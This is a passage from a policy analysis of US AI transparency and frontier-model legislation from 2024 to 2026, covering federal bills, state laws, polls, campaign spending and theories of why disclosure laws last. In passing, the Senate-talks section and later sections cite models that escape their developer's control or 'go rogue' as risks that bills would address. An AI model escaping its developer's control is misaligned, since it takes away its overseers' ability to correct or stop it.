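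The reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only a yearly summary without names. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations. Utah would have gained a power that it did not get when HB 286 died. Developers that redacted a published document would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, whereas California only requires them to keep one.

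The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule but could not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it also prevents the regulator from correcting a compute threshold that has become too high.

### Verification and emergency orders

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its methods and benchmarks. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned the developer and proposed a fix. In effect, the bill would create a federal version of the licensing system that Virginia considered before turning its proposal into a study.

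The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to a finding before officials saw it. The bill sets no direct penalty for a developer that rejects the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

The IVO applies an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that expected a model to speed up cancer research could therefore accept a higher chance of catastrophe than it would for a model that writes advertisements. It would have to estimate the model's value to society, a skill that security testers and accountants don't normally have.

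IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct. Without some protection, many firms might refuse the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would leave the threat of losing a license as the main check on a careless IVO.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing lets methods change without Congress rewriting technical standards. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned a similar plan, noting that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

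The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

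According to Rep. Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would protect companies from improvised orders by other agencies, but it would also remove any other legal tools a president might have used in a crisis.

The override of state law, which covered every law on model development in the June draft, shrank to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The office's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although its statement that the clause bars "new substantive obligations" might suggest that existing laws would stand. The summary gives no end date, so the narrower clause was apparently permanent.

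### One company in all three tiers

Suppose Congress enacted the July bill on January 1, 2027, and an invented company, Tern Labs, started training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that March. Over the previous 36 months, Tern had spent $1.4 billion on AI development and taken in $30 million in revenue. Its spending is high enough for the large tier, but its revenue is too low, so it is only a frontier developer.

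In August 2027, Tern discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. It has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report, but it does not need a framework or an auditor.

Developers check their figures on the first day of each month. On May 1, 2028, Tern's revenue for the past 36 months is $62 million, so it becomes a large developer. It has 90 days, until July 30, to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. If it publishes the framework two weeks late, each of the 14 days is a separate violation, so the maximum penalty is $14 million. California would not consider Tern a large developer yet, because its revenue is far below $500 million a year.

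Tern then grows very quickly, and on February 1, 2030, it becomes a very large developer, with 36-month totals of $5.4 billion in revenue and $11 billion in development spending. It must hire an IVO by May 2 if at least one has been licensed and available for a year by then.

On October 1, the IVO reports that Tern's filter for pathogen questions is too weak. Tern has until October 15 to say how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to judge the answer. By October 31, Tern must publish a redacted copy of the report and send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

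If the IVO had concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. If the secretary then ordered Tern to withdraw the model and Tern kept it running for three more days, the company could owe $30 million.

### The bill's reception, and whether a committee took it up

Many critics of the June draft liked the July bill better. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed it as the strongest plan so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI acknowledged progress but still objected to the override and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

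If the override took effect immediately, it could also end California's duties months before the federal ones began, because federal frameworks and audits would not start until a year after enactment. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases.

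The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) could give the impression that a committee approved it, because one subheading is about a measure that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which describes the FRONTIER Act well. Under that subheading, Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

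Almost certainly, no committee ever marked up the bill. A summer markup is very unlikely, because the sponsors introduced the bill just before the August recess. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, were still pressing House leaders to act on AI, as the title of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) indicates. Trahan rewrote the bill in November.

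### The Senate talks

Senators from both parties were working on their own bill, and for a few days in September its introduction seemed close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week. Reuters then obtained details of a draft, summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

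This was a larger bargain than the House one. Companies had fought the duty of care harder than any other part of SB 1047, and they wanted nothing from Congress more than the override.

Other senators had different proposals. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley already had his testing bill. Senators told reporters that none of these proposals was advancing, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

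The talks between Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of the month. They were still far from a deal on October 9, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Hashim and Irwin also reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January. Democrats had a good reason to wait, since they expected to win control of Congress, which would give them more say over the terms. No senator is known to have given this as the reason for the delay.

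In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft relied on outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies could pay, and it would have preempted some state laws.

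Safety advocates reacted harshly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Anthropic answered that the draft followed proposals it had been making publicly since June, but within days it said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

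The two bills' powers to block models differed less than the criticism suggests. The July FRONTIER Act used the same scale of harm as Anthropic's draft, also required an imminent risk, and would have closed off other federal ways to stop a model. Its advantage was mainly in oversight before an emergency. It would have licensed evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would only have registered them, and it would have required them to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate.

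### Three bills after the election

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Three new proposals for frontier models came out within a month of the election.

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version sets minimum federal standards that states may exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally signed on to this version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

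The same day, Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act that week.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the three bills have a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

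| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff |
| Disclosure | Probably most of the July bill's duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency | Presumably whatever the regulator needs to approve a model |
| Testing | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
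| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous, and models must meet federal standards | Yes, since no release is allowed without approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, with disclosure as a by-product. The other two would make disclosure a separate duty, so the public might learn something even if the regulator never acts.

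The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing. Federal evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, ending the reliance on voluntary access. The bill would make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms an outsider, which would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

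Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would first have to hire people who can test these models, and it has struggled to hire them.

None of the three bills can pass in the few weeks left of this Congress without an extraordinary rush, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Next year the committee chairs will be friendlier, but the bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

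### Where the interested parties stand

The White House does not appear to have endorsed any of the bills. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, but that approach is voluntary, and the bill would make it compulsory. The administration has consistently asked Congress for a single national standard that overrides state laws, and none of the three bills now contains one.

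The large laboratories mostly accept that there should be a federal law, but they argue about its terms. Judging by its draft, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators and a narrow power to block models in exchange for relief from some state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework, apparently OpenAI's, that included testing by CAISI and liability for severe harms, without a general exemption for companies that comply. The institute observed that the liability part was only a principle and that the hard work of drafting it remained.

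Smaller firms have less at stake in these bills than their advocates sometimes imply. One supporter, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praised the spending thresholds for letting smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with red tape. But a startup that makes hiring software would not be a frontier developer anyway. Its problem is the many state rules on how people use AI, which the July bill left in place. By narrowing the override to satisfy safety groups, Obernolte and Trahan also removed much of the reason for startups to support the bill.

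The safety groups disagree more about details than aims. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI objected most strongly to the override, which the new bills have dropped. Fathom supported the July version because it included a market for private verifiers. It would have less reason to like the SAFE AI Act, under which the government does the testing.

State officials have the most to lose from a federal override, and California's are planning further regulation. On November 18, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and placing independent monitors in the laboratories. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked the monitors, because they are a form of outside verification. It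 might not have blocked the cap, which was not among the three subjects it reserved for Congress.

Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, likewise says in the release that the bill leaves room for her state and others to set their own safeguards. Utah's HB 286 had died in March.

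### Whether the power to block models costs votes

A sponsor who cares mainly about disclosure might want these bills to cover nothing else. No committee or chamber has voted on any of them, so the only evidence is who has signed on and what they have objected to.

Both the July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act include a power to block models, but the July version had three Republican sponsors and the November version has none. The change to the bill's override of state law seems most likely to matter to Republicans, because the override was what the bill offered them. The comparison is rough, since Trahan also added self-improvement to the bill and Obernolte may still return as a sponsor.

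Several Republicans have also asked for a power to stop models. Hawley and Kennedy proposed versions of it, and the Senate draft contained one. Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told reporters in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The SAFE AI Act arguably gives the government the most control over models, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. One sponsor is very weak evidence against the idea that the power to block models drives Republicans away.

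Cruz, however, objected to how much authority Warner's bill gave the government. Companies also have far more reason to fight a law that can take a product off the market than one that makes them post a document. A narrow emergency power like the July bill's seems to provoke little opposition, since even Anthropic's draft contained one. Licensing and caps on the pace of research, which sponsors have added since the summer, could provoke much more.

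Separating the emergency power from the disclosure duties would also have drawbacks. The commerce secretary cannot stop a model that nobody has reported, so supporters of an emergency power need the disclosure duties. A bill with only those duties would add little to what three states already require, and its sponsors might struggle to interest Congress in it after a summer of AI break-ins. If they offered Republicans an override to make up for that, they would be proposing the same trade that safety groups rejected in June.

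## Explanations tested against the cases

Fifteen measures for collecting information about AI have met very different fates since 2020. They appear here in rough order of date.

| Measure and instrument | Sponsor's party | Vote | Industry position | Clauses removed | Legal form and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency AI inventories | Republican president, then a senator from each party | 350–80 and 83–11, inside a defense bill | No organized opposition | Some examples of sensitive AI | Order and statute. In force, but the statutory duty expires by early 2028 |
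| Crash reports | Issued under a Democratic president | None | Tesla wanted them ended | One-day deadline, some minor crashes | Agency order. In force |
| Order 14110 compute reports | Democratic president | None | Developers accepted the basic idea | None | Executive order. Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| SB 1047, California: safety duties and audits | Democratic | About three to one | Most large companies against | Several, at Anthropic's request | Bill. Newsom vetoed it |
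| 2024 federal incident bills: voluntary reports | Both | Voice vote in a House committee | IBM and a trade group praised the Senate bill | None | Bills. Expired |
| Chip Security Act: location checks | Both | 42–0 in committee | Chipmakers' association against | Faster deadlines, compulsory upgrades | Bill. Pending |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Both | None | Unclear | None | Bill. In committee |
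| SB 53, California: frameworks and incident reports | Democratic | 59–7 and 29–8 | Anthropic for, trade groups against | Audits | Statute. In force |
| RAISE Act, New York: the same | Democratic, with two Republicans | Wide margins | Industry alliance against | Audits, ban on risky releases, most of the fines | Statute. Starts in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois: the same, plus audits | Democratic, with Republican support | 52–5 and 110–0 | OpenAI and Anthropic for, TechNet against audits | None of note | Statute. Starts in 2027, audits in 2028 |
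| HB 797, Virginia: licensed verifiers | Democratic | 84–14 and 40–0 | Verification advocates for | The whole licensing plan | Statute ordering a study. The report seems to be late |
| HB 286, Utah: frameworks and child safety plans | Republican | 8–0 in committee | Unclear | None | Bill. Died in March 2026 |
| SB 951, California: layoff notices | Democratic | 56–15 and 29–10 | Chamber of Commerce against | Longer notice, first claim on other jobs | Statute. Starts in 2027 |
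| June 2026 testing order | Republican president | None | Some wanted a shorter test period | 60 of the 90 days in the draft | Executive order. In force, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act: disclosure and audits | Both, then Democratic only | None | Divided | Override of state law | Bill. Pending |

Only the inventories and the crash order have outlasted a change of party in the White House. Six explanations for survival are plausible, and comparing pairs of similar measures that had different outcomes helps to test them.

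### Low cost to companies

California provides the best evidence that bills are more likely to survive opposition when they cost developers less. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and compute threshold, and both required a written safety plan and incident reports, so they differed more in legal risk than in paperwork. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which exposed developers to damages and to penalties based on their training costs. A year later he signed SB 53, which had a maximum fine of $1 million.

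Other cases don't fit this explanation well. The Commerce Department expected its compute rule to take companies about 5,000 hours a year. The crash order takes them about 19,200 hours, almost four times as much, yet it survived and the compute rule did not. Congress let the 2024 incident bills expire even though they were voluntary. Apart from the child safety plan, Utah's HB 286 would have added little for a developer that already complied with California's law, but it never got a floor vote.

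Low cost gives companies less reason to fight a measure, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to push for it.

### Support from the largest developers

New York legislators dropped an audit clause from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. Eleven months later, Illinois legislators passed a requirement for yearly audits with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the two votes, California made safety frameworks compulsory, so the companies were already doing most of what an Illinois auditor would check.

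The endorsements may have helped, but Illinois had also postponed its audits until 2028 and left out the ban on risky releases that made New York's bill so contentious. There is no clear public record of why New York dropped its audit clause. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the same month that legislators removed the bill's audit requirement, so it is hard to tell whether endorsements help laws survive or companies endorse laws that legislators have already weakened.

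The Senate's 2024 incident bill also failed despite industry support. The crash order survived industry opposition. Tesla had more to lose from crash reports than any other company, and its chief executive was the president's largest donor, but the administration loosened the order instead of repealing it.

Legislators who accept a company's terms may lose public support. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

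### Statute instead of executive order

The agency inventories and Biden's compute reports both began under executive orders. Congress wrote the inventories into a statute in December 2022, so Trump could not have ended them on his own. The compute reports still depended on Biden's order and an unfinished rule when Trump returned to office, and he ended them on his first day.

However, the inventories had already carried over from Trump to Biden in January 2021, almost two years before the statute. The next change of president returned them to Trump, who had created them. The statute may have mattered less than neither president wanting to end them. Like the inventories in 2021, the crash order has no statute of its own.

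A new statute can also be fragile. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and New York repealed the entire text of the RAISE Act three months after Governor Hochul signed it. A statute's main advantage is that opponents need a majority to repeal it, while its defenders only have to block them. That advantage is largest in Congress, where most repeals need 60 votes in the Senate. It will not help the inventories when their statutory duty expires, because supporters will then need the votes to renew it.

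### Must-pass bills

Congress has enacted two of these reporting duties as minor clauses in large bills that members supported or opposed for other reasons. The inventories were part of the defense bill for 2023, and the December 2026 permitting act makes utilities report their electricity sales to data centers.

Clauses that powerful groups disliked did worse. Senators removed the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, and negotiators on that year's defense bill dropped a measure that would have made Nvidia serve American buyers first. Grassley's whistleblower amendment stalled when the defense bill did not reach the Senate floor in 2026. Putting a clause in a large bill seems to help it if few people care about it. That may be true of location checks for chips, but it is not true of rules for frontier models.

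This explanation also cannot account for the state laws, all of which passed as separate bills. The constitutions of California and Illinois limit most bills to one subject, so sponsors there have fewer chances to attach a disclosure rule to a bill on another subject.

### National security, jobs and child safety

Presenting a bill as protection against China can win votes from both parties, as the 42–0 committee vote for the Chip Security Act shows, but it has been less useful for getting bills enacted. The measure to make Nvidia serve Americans first failed even though its sponsors also cited competition with China.

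Concern about jobs is widespread, but it has not produced bipartisan votes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to hurt their careers and wages. In the three California Senate committees with votes listed by name, only Democrats voted for SB 951. A rule about layoffs affects employers in every district, and many of them are businesses that Republican legislators normally listen to.

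Child safety has the strongest record. According to Engine, state lawmakers introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026 and enacted at least a dozen, more than in any other category of AI law. But most of these laws regulate how chatbots behave and don't collect information. Tennessee legislators kept a bill's chatbot provisions and deleted its disclosure duties for frontier developers. Fiefia's HB 286 covered both subjects, and it died.

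Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored Texas's AI law, gave Bloomberg Government a reason for this pattern. He said legislators disagree about whether to regulate what AI could theoretically do or only things they are certain they don't want. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide is clearly in the second group. Most of the catastrophes that the frontier laws address have never happened, which makes transparency requirements harder to defend in a Republican legislature even though they are the milder kind of rule.

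### The White House

In early 2026, after Trump's order against state AI laws, Utah and Illinois considered bills that copied most of their duties from California. In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, the bill went no further after a unanimous committee vote, and the White House sent the leadership a memo saying it was "categorically opposed". In Illinois, where Democrats are in charge, at least 32 Republican representatives voted for a stricter bill, and the White House is not known to have sent a similar memo.

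Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that officials who hold a "choke point", such as a speaker of the House, often give in to pressure. That fits Utah. Fiefia said after the session there that the debate would continue next year, perhaps with a stronger bill. Illinois Republicans could vote for their state's bill knowing that it would pass without them, so their votes are weaker evidence of what they would do with a majority.

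The White House's stance explains little outside Republican states. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and the 2024 incident bills expired during Biden's term without known opposition from his administration. Grassley's bill has stalled in a committee run by another Republican. Trump's general dislike of regulation also gave no reason to expect that his road-safety agency would extend a mandatory reporting order and call it a way to supplant state laws.

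### What voters in both parties want

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, and did before the break-ins of 2026. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a national poll from April 2025 in which 56 percent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Republicans and Democrats were about equally pessimistic.

Results from later polls depend on the wording. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report polls that asked general questions. A University of Maryland survey, an AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Models Republican Voter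 Survey topline* (2026) tested particular rules.

| Poll | What respondents supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, from Axios | Regulating AI | 61% | 56% |
| Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 61% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, from Star-Telegram | A government "formal review process" that top AI models must go through before wide release | 64% | 76% |
| University of Maryland | Letting the government audit AI programs in use and make companies fix problems | 82% | 78% |
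| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Independent security testing "required by law for the most advanced AI systems" | 71% | Not surveyed |

The last question, asked by a group that campaigns for regulation, gave 750 Republican voters only three choices. The other two were voluntary testing by the companies and release with no testing standards. None of the choices mentioned cost, competition with China or which level of government would make the rule. Opponents of such a law would raise all three issues with a legislator who voted for it.

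Republicans and Democrats diverge more when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. The Washington Times reported that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in the United States to do so. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported a May 2026 poll in which six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans did not. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that 59 percent of Trump voters chose the federal government when asked who should set the rules, a view closer to Trump's position than to Fiefia's.

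AI is still not a settled party issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, far more agreement than on other subjects. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few people saw either party as better on AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

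Public opinion helps explain why legislators of both parties are willing to vote for these laws. It can't explain which laws survive, because HB 286 and other bills that failed were also popular. In the Verasight poll, 89 percent supported requiring companies to disclose safety test results, the same share supported an independent review before release, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. State legislatures have enacted disclosure requirements, but Congress has enacted none of the three measures.

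Broad support may also be weak. Navigator Research found that people wanted Congress to give AI more priority but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. A legislative leader who quietly shelves a popular bill takes little risk if few people base their vote on it.

### Party votes and campaign money

Political scientists have only begun to study votes on state AI bills. In *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024), Srinivas Parinandi and three colleagues found that Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI. The later votes on SB 53 and SB 951, both frontier-model laws, fit this finding. The Illinois vote doesn't, which suggests that a bill's terms and backers can overcome a party gap. Near-unanimous votes are also common in state legislatures, where leaders rarely schedule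 a vote on a bill that might lose, so a 110–0 vote is less remarkable than it looks.

If campaign money decided the fate of transparency laws, the effect should be visible in the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, dominated AI-related campaign spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic.

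The industry's side spent less. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from groups that favor light regulation and $44.4 million from safety advocates and groups that want to reduce the industry's political power. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

During the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won, according to CNBC, and Public First lost only one of its 11 races. But a committee can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

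Gage found that Leading the Future also lost all three competitive general-election races it chose, including the South Carolina Senate race. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups attacked 11 candidates for their ties to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. Gage warns that party may explain most of these results, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. Public First's results support that explanation, because the same network with the same message succeeded with Democrats and mostly failed with Republicans.

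The sponsors of transparency laws had mixed results:

- Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a June primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.
- Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a House seat in California with Public First's support.
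- Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, won in Utah's June primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Sponsoring such a law did not end anyone's career, and even Bores's defeat is hard to read as a vote against regulation. Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies had gotten very little for their money across 35 elections.

The timing of the campaign spending matters more than the total. Most of the money arrived after legislators had voted on the California and New York laws, so it could have affected those laws only as a threat. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores while Hochul was considering the RAISE Act, and she then insisted on a weaker law. She was also hearing from trade groups and from a White House that was about to act against state laws, so nobody can isolate the campaign's effect on her decision. Illinois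 legislators passed an audit law in May 2026, when the threat was most visible.

State legislatures may face more of this pressure from now on. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes money from both sides reaching state races, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Meta is funding committees that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California.

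### Why disclosure laws last or decay

The most useful research on this question is about older industries. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies on subjects such as food, pollution and bank lending. They describe a cycle in which every step has to work. People notice and understand what a company discloses, then change what they buy, where they work or whom they complain to, and the company sees this and changes its conduct. If people never see the information or cannot act on it, the company has no reason to change.

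In their account, a few companies bear the cost of disclosure every year, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who each gain a little. Legislators often pass such laws after a scandal. When public attention fades, the companies keep lobbying, and the law becomes narrower or its data less useful. A law tends to last if an organized group relies on the data, or if some of the companies gain from better disclosure.

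The federal inventory of toxic chemical releases shows both tendencies. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed more factories to file a shorter, less detailed form. Environmental groups and state officials who used the data objected, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. The history of mortgage data is similar. A temporary 1975 law made banks disclose where they lent. Community groups used the figures to confront banks that avoided their neighborhoods, and Congress extended the law, made it permanent and later added data on applicants' race.

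This research explains two cases that the six explanations handle poorly, the crash order and the 2024 incident bills. Both dealt with reports of AI failures, and the bills were cheaper for companies and had more industry support. But NHTSA investigators relied on the crash reports, so the agency had its own reasons to keep them. NIST, which would have run the incident database, does not investigate companies, so no official would have lost anything when the bills expired.

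It also gives reasons to doubt that some of the laws now in force will last. In the first year that New York asked employers whether automation had caused layoffs, none reported that it had, so the cycle there failed at its first step. In California, only officials can read incident reports, so journalists and researchers cannot become the group that defends the reporting requirement. The frameworks that companies publish have better prospects because watchdogs such as the Midas Project already use them to accuse companies of breaking their commitments.

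Auditing firms will earn money from the Illinois law and will probably lobby to keep it, though they may be less eager for the state to inspect their work.

### Few cases and overlapping causes

No pair of cases isolates a single cause. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, legislators removed the liability for damages, Newsom's experts published their report, Anthropic moved from cautious approval to endorsement, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, which left a gap for California to fill. Any of these changes might explain why Newsom signed SB 53. Several explanations also overlap, since developers are more likely to support a law that imposes few burdens on them.

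Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office in all three states with frontier-model laws. Republican votes in those states show that many Republicans can accept the rules, but not that a Republican majority would pass them or leave them alone after taking power. The only close test is Utah, where there was one committee vote before the leadership intervened.

The choice of cases also matters, because the well-known bills are those that passed or caused a fight. If the hundreds of others included many popular, low-cost disclosure bills that failed without attracting attention, low cost and public support would be even weaker explanations than they seem.

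### Whether the survivors merely require little

A skeptic could argue that companies and governors let a law survive only if it changes nothing. The table gives this some support, since legislators or officials weakened almost every measure they kept, with Illinois the main exception. SB 53 probably required no report about any of 2026's known break-ins, and California's attorney general used older laws when he sued OpenAI over one of them.

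But many of the failures also required little, including the incident bills, the compute reports and HB 286. The strictest frontier-model law won the most lopsided votes, and the crash order still produces thousands of reports a year even though the company that files most of the driver-assistance reports objects to it. Modest demands may be close to necessary for a new law on frontier models, but they aren't enough for it to survive.

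A law can also last for decades without proof that it works. Los Angeles County has posted hygiene grades in restaurant windows since 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning, and the policy became a standard example of successful disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the data and found no good evidence of that effect.

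Legislators strengthened the mortgage law once people were using its data, which supports a more hopeful reply to the skeptic. Similarly, New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California had, and Illinois added audits. Each legislature found it easier to extend a rule that companies were already following than to write a stricter one from scratch. But New York and California have not amended their laws to match Illinois's.
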